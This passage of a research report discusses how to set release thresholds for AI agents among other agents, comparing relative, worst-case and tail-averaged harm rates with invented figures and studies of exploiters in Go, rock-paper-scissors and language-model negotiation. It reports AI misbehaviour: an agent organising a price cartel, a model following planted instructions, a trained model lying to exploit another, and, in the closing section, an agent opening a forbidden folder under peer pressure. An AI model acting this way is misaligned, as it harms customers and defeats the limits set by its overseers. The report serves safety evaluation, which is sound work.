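| Nobody | Does adding the agent cause harm that wouldn't otherwise occur? | Measuring harm in the whole group |

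A candidate can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. In Vending-Bench Arena, a candidate that sometimes joined cartels might look acceptable next to Opus 4.6, which organised one, but unacceptable next to GPT-5.5, which never agreed to one. The developer should name the rival before the test, because otherwise it could pick whichever rival makes its candidate look good.

Comparing the candidate agent with a person is fairest when the agent takes over a job that people do now. But even if both have the same harm rate per encounter, an agent that handles ten times as many encounters as the person did will do ten times as much harm.

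For the comparison with an empty seat, the developer has to count harm in the whole group, since an absent agent has a harm rate of zero. Suppose two sellers fix prices in 4% of simulated markets, and the rate rises to 9% when the candidate joins as a third seller (both figures are invented). The extra five percentage points count against the candidate even if it never proposed a cartel. Likewise, an agent that calmed a conflict between the others would get credit. Because the number of sellers could also affect the rate, the developer should also test a simple scripted seller in the third seat. The empty-seat comparison can't use the two-agent table from the first section, because removing the candidate leaves its counterpart alone.

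### The argument for comparing

The case for a relative threshold has three steps:

1. Nobody knows how difficult a given reference population is. A score of 3% might be excellent among fraudsters and poor among honest agents.
2. The candidate and the reference face the same population, so they face the same difficulty.
3. The difference between their scores therefore reflects the systems and not the population.

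The starting point is sound, and comparing the two models removes some errors. If a simulated customer is unusually patient, both models will probably look safer than they are, and part of that error cancels out.

But two systems can face the same population without finding it equally difficult. In the invented example, the candidate beats its predecessor with today's mix, by 3.1% to 3.8%, and loses with the later mix, by 7.2% to 4.5%. The difference between the scores is itself a weighted average:

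difference = w₁(c₁ − r₁) + w₂(c₂ − r₂) + … + wₖ(cₖ − rₖ)

Here cᵢ and rᵢ are the harm rates of the candidate and the reference with counterparts of type i. The candidate is 7 points worse with copies of itself, 2 points better with both rivals' models and older models, and equal with people. Because it is worse with one type and better with others, which system wins depends on the weights. If it were at least as good with every type, it would win or tie under any mix.

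The relative verdict depends more on the mix here than the absolute one does. If the other types keep their proportions to one another, the candidate falls behind its predecessor once its own copies exceed about 18% of encounters, but it doesn't reach the 6% limit until they make up 39%. A developer that knew only that today's share was between 5% and 20% could tell that the candidate passes the absolute test, but not whether it passes the relative one.

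Testing each system with copies of itself causes another problem, because the candidate and its predecessor then meet different counterparts. The developer could test both with copies of the predecessor instead. That would make the comparison fairer, but it would leave out the encounters in which the candidate does worst.

Comparing two systems also takes more runs than scoring one, because both results contain sampling error. With 1,000 runs for each system, the current difference of 0.7 points has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Reducing the standard error to half the difference would take roughly 5,400 runs per system. Using identical line-ups and starting conditions for both systems may reduce this number.

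The developer must also say what happens when the result is uncertain. If a gate blocks only candidates that are clearly worse, developers have an incentive to run small tests, which rarely show a clear difference. It is safer to require the developer to show that the candidate is not worse by more than the margin.

### When the reference is unsafe

A candidate can perform better than a bad reference and still be dangerous. In OpenAI's message-board test, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the planted instructions in 52% of runs. A successor that followed them in 50% of runs would have counted as an improvement.

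Developers have good reason to prefer a released predecessor to an untested model as the reference for a relative threshold. Millions of people may have used the predecessor, and its developer has seen which failures led to real damage. This record is weaker evidence about how the predecessor behaves with other agents, because it may have mostly worked alone. The developer should accept a reference only if it has already passed a test that doesn't depend on comparison with another model.

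### Small losses that add up

If each release may do up to 10% more harm than the one before, the harm rate after ten releases can be 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the original. Starting from the predecessor's 3.8%, it could reach 9.9% even though every release passed. Ten releases need not take long, since Vending-Bench Arena alone tested at least five Claude models between February and July 2026.

Developers usually set a positive margin to allow for sampling error. With a margin of zero, the test would block about half of the candidates that are exactly as safe as their predecessors. But if the developer allows the same margin again with each release, small declines in safety can add up.

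One remedy is to compare every candidate with the best earlier release instead of the latest. However, the best of many measured scores is probably partly luck. If ten releases all had a true rate of 3.8% and each had 1,000 runs, the lowest measured score would be about 2.9% on average. A 10% allowance would then set the limit near 3.2%, and an eleventh release that was just as safe would usually fail. The developer can avoid this by running the best earlier release again alongside each candidate and using the new score, but it then has to keep that model in working order and deal with changes in the population between editions.

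### Improvements that go round in a circle

If models are tested with the same population of counterparts in the same mix and compared on one average score, the scores put them in a single order. If the gate instead requires a candidate to do better than its predecessor with most types of counterpart, model A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, as these invented figures show.

| Release (invented figures) | Rivals' models | Older models | People |
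|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Second | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Third | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Fourth | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |

Each release does less harm than the one before with two of the three counterpart types, yet the fourth does more harm than the first with all three. The comparison is also circular among the first three releases, because the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first would beat the third.

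Average scores can produce the same sequence if the mix of counterparts changes between releases. Say the developer tests the second release only with people and older models, the third only with people and rivals' models, and the fourth only with older models and rivals' models, weighting the two types equally each time. Every release then beats its predecessor. Real mixes rarely change this much, but a population that follows the market does change between releases.

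The reply is that circles result from a flaw in how the developer compares releases, and that scoring every release against the same population of counterpart agents, in the same mix, prevents them. This works as long as the developer reruns the earlier releases whenever it changes the population.

### What official texts allow

Relative reasoning is already common in AI safety policy, though mostly about capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of companies that build advanced models, describes the practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Its "Relative Capability Assessments" compare "the capabilities of new models against those of previously evaluated models". A developer can use them to show that a new model's risk is acceptable if the model is less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as one that particular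 safeguards made safe and the developer applies similar safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum expects comparisons with reference models to be conclusive mostly for models well below the leading ones. If a new model outperforms every reference model, a modest gain may still be acceptable when the model is far from a dangerous threshold, but the developer should investigate further when it is near one.

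In the European Union, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI, has a more detailed provision. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Companies that sign can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for a particular risk. In the English text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the new model has to meet three conditions:

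- The company foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The model's scores on relevant capability benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference's scores.
- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety measures that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

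The reference must either have passed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code's chapter appeared. The company must also know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. These conditions largely address the objection about unsafe references, although older models can qualify without the full assessment. If a reference loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

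The provision also limits the build-up of small losses. A company may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk, and these gains could add up over many releases. But a new model that skips part of the full assessment apparently can't become the next reference, so the company would have to keep comparing against a fully assessed model or one from before the chapter.

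*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. The company can show that Opus is safe, then apply similar safeguards to Sonnet. This shortcut would be risky for a multi-agent gate. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, Sonnet 4.6 agents reached a truce far less often than Mythos 5 agents. A less capable model can be worse at resolving conflicts or spotting a liar, so low scores on capability tests don't show that it is safe among other agents.

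Passing the comparison reduces a company's obligations, for instance by removing the need for independent outside evaluators, but the company must still decide whether the risk is acceptable. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* separately requires companies to set acceptance criteria, apply them with a safety margin and proceed only if the risks are acceptable. It also exempts a company from its security commitment for any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download.

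Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It could then make the change only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it publicly acknowledged the change, and if its safeguards stayed "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also says "we may adjust our requirements" in such a case. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

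The clause makes the least careful developer the reference point. It is stricter than a simple comparison with a rival's safeguards, because OpenAI would also have to consider the overall risk. However, several companies could each lower their safeguards and truthfully conclude that their own contribution to that risk was small.

This wording dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported a rewrite of the framework, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement for the clause.

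Other thresholds use a fixed baseline, which is closer to a comparison with an empty seat. Among the policies METR surveyed, OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical risk counts help to novices beyond the "baseline of tools available in 2021". One of Google DeepMind's thresholds uses a baseline without generative AI, and Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. A fixed baseline stops small losses from accumulating because it doesn't change when new models are released.

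None of these provisions requires companies to compare how two models behave among other agents. The Code comes nearest, because it lists collusion, poor coordination and conflict with other AI systems as possible sources of risk, and a known difference in such behaviour could stop a company from calling a model similarly safe. But the Code's comparison uses capability benchmarks and doesn't require the company to run agents together to look for that difference. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a related gap in another of its methods, which typically tests models in isolation and may miss what someone could do by combining several. OpenAI lists collusion with oversight models as a research topic but sets no relative threshold for it.

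### Adding an absolute limit

A developer can require the candidate to pass both tests:

candidate's score ≤ limit, and candidate's score ≤ reference's score + margin

The table applies this rule with a limit of 6% and a margin of zero.

| Case (invented figures) | Candidate | Reference | Within the limit? | No worse than reference? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's mix | 3.1% | 3.8% | Yes | Yes | Pass |
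| Own copies at 25% of encounters | 4.6% | 4.0% | Yes | No | Fail |
| Later mix | 7.2% | 4.5% | No | No | Fail |
| Unsafe reference | 8.0% | 9.0% | No | Yes | Fail |

The absolute limit stops a bad reference from letting a bad candidate through, and it caps the harm that can build up through small increases. If each release may have a harm rate 10% higher than the last, starting from 3.8%, the fifth release could reach 6.1% and would fail. The fourth would pass at 5.6%, so harm could still grow by almost half before the limit stopped it. The relative test is useful below the limit, where an absolute threshold alone would let a candidate at 5.9% replace a model at 3.8%.

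In the last row of the table, if the developer blocks the candidate at 8% and keeps selling the predecessor at 9%, the more harmful product stays on the market. The developer should then restrict or withdraw the predecessor, or at least replace it with the candidate until a safer model is ready.

The combined rule still depends on the population, because both scores come from the same mix. With today's mix, the candidate passes both tests despite its 12% harm rate with its own copies. A developer can reduce this dependence by applying the relative test separately to each type of counterpart. The candidate would then fail regardless of the weights, because its predecessor's harm rate with copies of itself is 5%.

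This stricter version can also block good models by chance. If there are 20 types and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a candidate exactly as safe as its predecessor would fail about 64% of the time. The developer would need a margin for each type, and enough runs with each to keep that margin small.

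## Worst-case thresholds

Under a worst-case threshold, good results with most counterparts can't make up for a bad result with one, such as the 12% harm rate with the candidate's own copies in the invented example. The developer no longer has to estimate each counterpart's share of encounters. But "worst" can mean three things, and people often confuse them.

| Worst result (invented figures) | How the developer finds it | Candidate | Predecessor |
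|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fixed population | Take the highest rate among the four ordinary types | 12% | 5% |
| With a trained exploiter | Train or search for a counterpart that brings out harm | 30% | 35% |
| With any possible counterpart | No test can find it | At least 30% | At least 35% |

Researchers who study games call the third one *exploitability*. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it as an agent's performance against its worst-case opponent. Calculating it exactly requires working through every possible line of play, which is feasible only in small games, so they train an opponent to do as well as it can against the agent and use its result as an estimate. In small games, this estimate converged to the exact value. In large games, and in open-ended conversations between two language models, which have even more possible lines of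 play, the exact value is unknown, so a successful opponent shows only that the worst case is at least that bad.

With the limit at 6%, the first test blocks the candidate but would have passed its predecessor. The exploiter test fails both models, even though the candidate's 30% is an improvement on its predecessor's 35%. The two tests also rank the models' safety in opposite order, so the developer has to specify in advance which kind of worst case the limit refers to.

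Worst-case tests give a developer that wants to pass a reason to leave out counterparts likely to produce bad results, because adding a counterpart can make the worst result worse but never better.

### Repeated rock-paper-scissors

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark that measures both average and worst-case results. It uses 43 scripted bots from two programming competitions held in the early 2000s. Some always play rock or follow the digits of pi. The best ones run several models of how the opponent chooses and act on whichever has worked so far.

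A match has 1,000 throws, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, so a result of 100 means 100 more wins than losses. Each bot gets one score for its average result against the 43 bots, weighted equally, and another for how heavily it loses to the one that beats it by the most.

| Bot | Average result | Loss to its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of the second competition | 288 | 4 |
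| Halbot | 212 | 176 |
| Russrocker4 | 172 | 530 |
| Markovbails | 111 | 18 |
| Random player | 0 | 1 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

Russrocker4 has the eighth-best average, well ahead of Markovbails, but one opponent beats it by 530 points. It dropped to 29th place when Lanctot and colleagues subtracted each player's worst loss from its average. The random player has the opposite problem. Nobody can exploit it, but it never exploits anyone's mistakes, much like an agent that avoids harm by refusing every task.

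The researchers also trained exploiters against every bot, using two learning algorithms with four memory lengths each, and kept the best of the eight results. The exploiters won by 420 points on average, while each bot's worst opponent among the 43 won by an average of 316. The fixed population therefore revealed about three-quarters of the loss that training did, and only half for some bots. That is quite good for a population that nobody designed for the purpose, and it took far less computing. But rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, and programmers wrote these bots to beat one another. A population of ordinary commercial agents would probably miss more.

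### Tuning a model to a known population

Lanctot and colleagues then trained a single program to beat the whole population. It won by about 220 points on average when tested against the same 43 bots it had trained with. They repeated the experiment with 50 different splits, each using 33 bots for training and the other ten for the test. The program won by only 120 to 130 points against the held-out bots.

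More than 40% of its advantage therefore disappeared against held-out bots. A developer that trains its candidate against the reference population until it passes should expect to lose some of the improvement when the candidate faces unfamiliar agents. The remaining 120 to 130 points are well above zero, so the program had also learned something general about weak opponents. Also training it to recognise which bot it was facing added 11 to 16 points against the held-out bots.

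It is unclear how far this result applies to harm. The program has to learn a bot's habits to beat it, but a model that has learned not to cheat customers may not need to know much about those customers. The experiment could also understate the problem, because the held-out bots came from the same competitions as the training bots, and a rival's next model may be much less familiar than those held-out bots were.

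The practical remedy is to withhold part of the reference population from the people who train the candidate, as Melting Pot does. The developer can then publish the worst result with the familiar counterparts next to the worst result with the held-out ones. If the held-out result is much worse, the candidate may have learned to handle only the familiar counterparts. Once the developer uses the held-out results to improve the candidate, those counterparts are no longer held out.

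### A losing line of play in Go

Some of the rock-paper-scissors bots had weak spots, which is not very surprising because they were simple programs. Weak spots would be much more surprising in KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. It was far better than any person, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it since 2019.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move. The trained program still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined so many positions that a move could take over an hour on a good home computer.

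The exploiter loses to amateur Go players, and it beats KataGo only by luring it into a blunder that a person would avoid. A developer that filled its reference population with the strongest available players would never have included it. Years of normal public play had not revealed the weakness either, as far as the researchers know.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to the program's training. The exploiter won less and less often, until it won none of 50 games against one updated version. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version, with KataGo searching more deeply than in the 50 games.

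Comparing 30% with 35% in the invented example requires an exploiter trained against each model, with the same amount of effort. If the developer had trained one exploiter against the predecessor and reused it on the candidate, a low result might only mean that the exploiter's old strategy no longer works.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table gives the exploiters' win rates. In it, "heavy search" means the defended program examined over 65,000 positions per move.

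| Defence | Exploiters the defender had trained against, or the original one | Newly trained exploiters |
|---|---|---|
| More training on examples of known attacks | 0% | 91% with moderate search |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% with moderate search; another won 42% with heavy search |
| A different kind of neural network | 2.5% with moderate search | 78% with heavy search |

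All three defences worked against old attacks but failed against new ones, so the defended programs would have passed a test that used only old exploiters. For the first two defences, the new exploiters needed between 5% and 26% of the computing used to build the program they beat.

The defences did make attacks harder. The exploiter that won 81% of games against the second program won 4% when that program searched eight times as much. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, describes a similar drop, from 65% to 27%, for an exploiter of the first program. A release gate should therefore test the candidate at the settings customers will use, because a model that is safe when it reasons at length may be easy to exploit in a faster mode that reasons less.

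### Other games and language models

Later studies found similar gaps outside Go. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) compared the champion program of a card-game competition with a new program that looks ahead before each turn. The two were roughly even when they played each other, but a trained exploiter beat the champion in 90.1% of games and the new program in 61.9%. The head-to-head result did not reveal this gap of 28 percentage points, although the new program's settings differed somewhat between the two comparisons.

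People can also find weaknesses that a trained exploiter misses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes fighting-game agents trained against populations of opponents. Almost all of them were harder for exploiters to beat than an agent trained without such opponents. Human players could still beat these population-trained agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

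*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) provides the closest evidence for language models. In its game, two players exchange messages and then divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one player as to the other. The researchers trained a small model to earn as much as possible against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI whose parameters stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. It sometimes lied about who valued the coins more, and the large model believed it. One run against another OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, produced a similar result.

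Both of the larger models were set to reason very little, and the researchers did not show whether more reasoning would have protected them. The exploiters trained only to increase their own earnings, whereas the exploiter in a release gate tries to make the candidate harm someone. A model that believes false claims may be vulnerable to both kinds of exploiter, but the earnings in this study, like the win rates in the game studies, are not estimates of harm.

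### The objection that nothing would pass

The results so far support an argument against worst-case thresholds altogether:

1. Every useful model has some weakness that a counterpart could use to bring out harm.
2. A tester who searches long enough will find one.
3. A strict limit on the worst result will therefore block every release, including releases that make things better.

The Go studies make the first two steps plausible. All three defences failed, even though Go should be an easy place to build a robust program, since players can only make legal moves and the programs are trained to compete from the start. A candidate that writes messages and uses tools has many more ways to go wrong. If the third step also holds, the developer learns nothing from a worst-case limit, because every model gets the same result.

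The second step isn't always true. Piche and colleagues used a different training method to produce a model that cooperates with cooperative partners and punishes greedy ones. New exploiters trained against it could not gain an advantage and learned to cooperate instead. This is encouraging, but the model had trained specifically for the two-player games in which it was tested, and two of the method's eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour.

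A counterpart with no limits can also make the test meaningless. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, explain why using cooperative games, in which both players share a reward. A counterpart rewarded only for its partner's failure sabotages the task, so no partner can do well and the test reveals no weakness that anyone could fix. Similarly, a delivery agent can't succeed if its customer never gives an address.

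Their solution is to admit only rational counterparts, meaning those whose behaviour would be the best choice with at least one possible partner. In their small example game, this rules out the move that ruins every outcome but keeps moves that punish a predictable partner. The partner can protect itself from these by varying its play. A release gate could borrow the idea by requiring that the exploiter has something to gain, as a fraudster does. That would leave out vandals, who may accept a loss to do damage, so the developer would need to test for them separately.

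### Limiting the exploiter

The main reply to the objection is to limit the exploiter's information, access and budget, and to publish those limits with the result.

| Limit | Weak exploiter | Strong exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reads only public documents about the candidate | Has records of many past encounters |
| Access | Sends messages through the normal service | Practises on its own copy of the candidate |
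| Budget | Has one short conversation | Trains for weeks |

Wang and colleagues reported that their exploiter could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's parameters, and that its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. Without such details, a reader can't tell whether a 97% win rate came from a weakness that was easy to find or from an enormous effort.

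The attacker's budget alone can decide whether an agent passes. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports tests in which language-model attackers tried to manipulate language-model agents in 21 scenarios. The attacker remembered earlier attempts and could change its approach, while the defender started afresh each time. Attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases when only the first round counted and in 7.9% to 16.8% when they had 15 rounds. With a limit of 6%, the first results would pass and the second would fail. Using different attackers also helped, as three together found about twice as many successful inputs as the best single one, although they also used three times the budget.

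A developer can therefore measure how the result changes with effort instead of giving a single worst case:

| Exploiter's training time (invented figures) | Candidate's harm rate | Predecessor's harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 4% | 9% |
| One week | 15% | 24% |
| One month | 30% | 35% |

With a 6% limit and a one-day budget, the candidate passes and its predecessor fails, so the test now shows the improvement. With a one-month budget, both fail. The developer can also set a higher limit for the larger budget, or require that breaking the new model takes more effort than breaking the old one.

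The choice of budget still needs to be justified. It seems reasonable to base it on what an attacker could gain, so a model that handles large payments would face a more determined exploiter than one that books restaurant tables. But an attack that takes a lot of effort to discover may be easy to copy. A Go expert among Wang and colleagues studied the exploiter's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90% of the time, without computer assistance. Once somebody publishes a method, a budget limit based on the effort of finding it no longer offers protection.

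Limits on access can fail in a similar way. The Go exploiter had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of games against one other strong program and 3.5% against another. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. Someone could practise on an open-weight model and then try the same approach on a closed one. If the candidate will have open weights, the developer should assume from the start that attackers have their own copies. All these tests also stop when the developer stops training the exploiter, while real counterparts may keep learning after release.

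### Averaging over the worst cases

An average over the worst few per cent of cases falls between the ordinary average and the single worst result. Banks use a similar measure, called expected shortfall, to estimate how much they would lose on their worst days. For a release gate, the developer ranks counterpart types by harm rate, selects from the worst down until they make up a chosen share of encounters, and averages the harm rate over that share.

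| Encounters included (invented figures) | Today's mix | Later mix |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Worst 20% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Worst 50% | 4.6% | 12.0% |
| All | 3.1% | 7.2% |

Half of the worst 20% of today's encounters are with the candidate's own copies, at a rate of 12%, and half are with rivals' models, at 3%, so the average is 7.5%. Averaging over a very small share of the worst encounters gives the worst rate in the population, and averaging over all encounters gives the ordinary score. With today's mix, the candidate stays within the 6% limit only if the share is at least 30%.

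This measure can include an exploiter without the exploiter alone determining the result. If exploiters made up 1% of encounters, the worst 5% would be one-fifth encounters with exploiters and four-fifths encounters with own copies, and the result would be (30 + 4 × 12) / 5 = 15.6%. The developer would still have to guess how common exploiters are, but that guess would affect the result less than the decision to include or ignore them.

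The developer has to sort groups of encounters, such as types or line-ups. A single encounter either causes harm or doesn't, so if individual encounters were sorted, the worst 5% would be all the harmful ones plus enough harmless ones to reach 5%. Sorting individual encounters works only if the developer also records how serious each harm was, for instance as a sum of money.

The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the groups. The earlier example split own copies into those that share an operator, with a harm rate of 4%, and those that don't, with 20%. If each makes up 5% of today's encounters, the split raises the average harm rate in the worst 5% from 12% to 20%, although the candidate hasn't changed. The developer should therefore fix both the groups and the share before the test. A share of 5% or 10% seems a sensible start, but there is no theoretical basis for choosing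 the right number.

### Rare harm and noisy results

When a test finds no harm, the true rate of harm may still be too high. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n.

| Runs, all without harm | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
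| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 300 runs without harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 cases in a million encounters. If one of the 300 runs did cause harm, the highest plausible rate would rise to about 1.6%.

These bounds apply only to the counterpart used in the test. KataGo lost none of its 50 games against the old exploiter, which put that exploiter's true win rate below about 6%. This bound was probably correct, but it did not apply to the retrained exploiter, which won almost half its games. More games against the old exploiter would have made the estimate more precise without revealing KataGo's weakness to the retrained one.

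To show that the highest harm rate with any type in a population is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 harm-free runs with every type, or 6,000 runs for 20 types. But a candidate that does harm in only 0.2% of encounters with each type would almost certainly have at least one harmful run among the 6,000. Requiring zero harmful runs would then block a candidate whose harm rate is one-fifth of the limit. The developer can avoid this by allowing a few failures and using more runs to keep the same confidence.

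Sampling error also makes the worst result look worse than it is. If a candidate has a true harm rate of 3% with each of 20 types of counterpart, and is tested in 100 runs with each, some types will show 1% by chance and others 6% or more. The highest of the 20 measured rates will average about 6.5%, and the candidate will exceed a 6% limit in nearly half of such tests. With 1,000 runs per type, the highest measured rate falls to about 4%. Adding more types increases the error, so a developer that tests more widely is more likely to fail a safe model.

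The effect also appears in the game studies. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, no opponent can expect to beat a player that chooses completely at random, yet Lanctot and colleagues measured a worst loss of about 9 points for such a player. They suggest that this came partly from taking the maximum of noisy estimates. Rubin reports both the exploiter's peak result against the card-game champion, 97.0%, and the average of its last five evaluations, 90.1%.

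A developer can correct most of this error by testing in two stages. It first runs all 20 types briefly and picks the three or four with the highest harm rates. It then runs those types many more times and calculates their rates from the new runs alone, because it used the first results to select them. Similarly, the developer can save the version of an exploiter that did best during training, but should measure its harm rate in fresh encounters.

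## How release and adaptation change the population

The thresholds described so far apply to the population in the test. The population outside the test will change after the release for three reasons. Other companies will release new models and retire old ones, many copies of the candidate will come into use, and its counterparts, both agents and people, will learn how to deal with it.

| Cause of change | Data a developer has before release | What stays uncertain |
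|---|---|---|
| Other companies release or retire models | Announced retirement dates, and how fast past releases spread | When rivals will release their next models, and how those will behave |
| Copies of the candidate come into use | The predecessor's growth, and the developer's own sales plans | How well the candidate will sell, and whom its copies will meet |
| Counterparts learn to respond | Simulations, and records of how people exploited earlier models | Tactics that nobody has tried yet |

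Of these changes, a developer can most easily forecast the growth in copies of its own model. It knows how fast customers moved to the predecessor, and it controls the price, the launch date and which of its products will switch to the new model. It can guess from past launches how often rivals will replace their models, but not how the replacements will behave, as the sudden changes between Claude versions showed. Learning by counterparts is the hardest to forecast, because none outside the company has dealt with the candidate yet.

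In the invented example, the 10% for the model's own copies is a forecast, even in today's mix. An unreleased model has no copies in use, so this figure has to be an estimate for the first weeks after launch, perhaps based on the predecessor's current share.

### When own copies change the verdict

Let s be the share of the candidate's encounters that are with its own copies, h its harm rate with them, and r its average harm rate with everyone else. Its score is then sh + (1 − s)r, which reaches the limit L when

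s = (L − r) / (h − r)

In the invented example, L is 6% and h is 12%. If the other types keep their current proportions to one another, r is (0.30 × 3 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.20 × 1) / 0.90 = 2.1%, which gives the 39% from the first section. But those proportions will probably change too, for instance because customers give up older models first. The table shows how much such changes affect the result.

| The other counterparts (invented figures) | Average harm rate with them | Share of own copies at which the score reaches 6% |
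|---|---|---|
| People only | 1.0% | 45% |
| Older models only | 2.0% | 40% |
| Today's proportions | 2.1% | 39% |
| Proportions in the later mix | 2.4% | 37.5% |
| Rivals' current models only | 3.0% | 33% |

The developer can use these figures to report which mixes its verdict holds for. The candidate passes if its own copies make up less than 33% of encounters, whichever of the three other types it meets. It fails if they make up more than 45%. Between 33% and 45%, the verdict depends on the other types. This is more useful than a score of 3.1%, because readers who expect a different market can look up their own case.

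Sampling error makes the range less precise. If the developer ran 250 encounters with own copies, the true harm rate could plausibly be from 8% to 16%, and the candidate would reach the limit when own copies made up between 66% and 28% of counterparts. With 1,000 encounters, the plausible shares narrow to between 49% and 33%. A cautious developer would combine the high estimate from the 1,000 encounters, 14%, with the least favourable other counterparts, and promise a pass only for shares of own copies up to about 27%.

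To estimate when the candidate will reach a given share of encounters with its own copies, the developer needs a growth rate. Suppose there are now 10 encounters with own copies for every 90 with others, and this ratio doubles every two months, as it did for the predecessor (this rate is also invented). The share is 31% after four months and 47% after six, so the candidate crosses the 39% line soon after the fifth month. If the ratio doubles only every four months, the candidate crosses the line after about ten months.

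The growth rate has to be based on encounters rather than sales, because a model with a fifth of all customers could meet itself in most of its encounters if those customers run teams of copies. There seems to be no public record of which companies' agents meet each other.

### Why groups can tip

The range above assumes constant harm rates, but in a group a small change in the mix of agents can alter what every member does or gets. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a disaster strikes unless at least half the players contribute to preventing it. Players who don't contribute keep one point each, and everyone gets two points if the group avoids the disaster. With 32 contributors among 64 players, the group earns 32 + 128 = 160 points. If one contributor stops, the group earns 33.

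The researchers instructed three small commercial models to write either selfish or public-spirited strategies for this game and two others. They then ran groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players with every possible number of selfish strategies, drawing 200 groups for each combination. The resulting curve of group welfare against the selfish share is a good precedent for reporting a range of mixes. Willis and colleagues suggest that welfare should ideally decline gradually as the selfish share grows. A developer could similarly check whether harm rises gradually as the share of its own copies grows. If harm jumps somewhere between 30% and 40% own copies, the formula can't reliably predict the limit, and the developer has to run groups at several shares in between.

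Groups can also tip to a shared choice when the rules set no threshold. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired language-model agents at random and had each choose a letter. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last few encounters, and nobody told them they belonged to a group. Groups of 24 still settled on a single letter, and with three of the four models they did so within 15 rounds.

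Once a group had agreed, the researchers introduced a *committed minority*, agents that always chose a different letter. If there were enough of them, everyone else switched. The share required varied widely. It was about 2% in one case with Llama 3 70B, or one agent in a group of 48, but 67% for one convention among Llama 2 agents. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their less favoured letter without any committed agents. Similar experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%, so a developer that relied on this figure could have greatly overestimated or underestimated the share needed.

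The experiment also shows why short tests can miss such effects. In 10,000 first choices between two letters, Llama 3.1 agents picked each about half the time, and they still showed no overall preference in their second encounter. By the third, they chose one letter 56% of the time, and the preference grew with further encounters until the group agreed on that letter. A developer that tested single agents, or stopped after two encounters, would have missed this preference.

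Ashery and colleagues showed that enough committed agents can switch a group of language models from one agreed letter to another, and that the number needed depends on the model. But the choice of letter was harmless, agents were paired at random, and each group used only one model. The results therefore don't show that a few dishonest agents could spread dishonesty as easily.

### Teammates who change their minds

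An experiment by Check Point, a security software company, comes closer to that question. Laurmaa, an engineer there, describes it in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. The company gave an agent a report to write but forbade it to open the folder that contained a file it needed, so the agent could obey only by saying it was stuck and asking for help. Before each step, the agent read messages from ten scripted teammates. Laurmaa reports the share of runs in which the agent opened the folder.

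| What the teammates did | Agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| *First series* | |
| No pressure | 33% |
| Argued that a brief look would cost less than the delay | 9% |
| Insisted that the ban was over | 11% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% |
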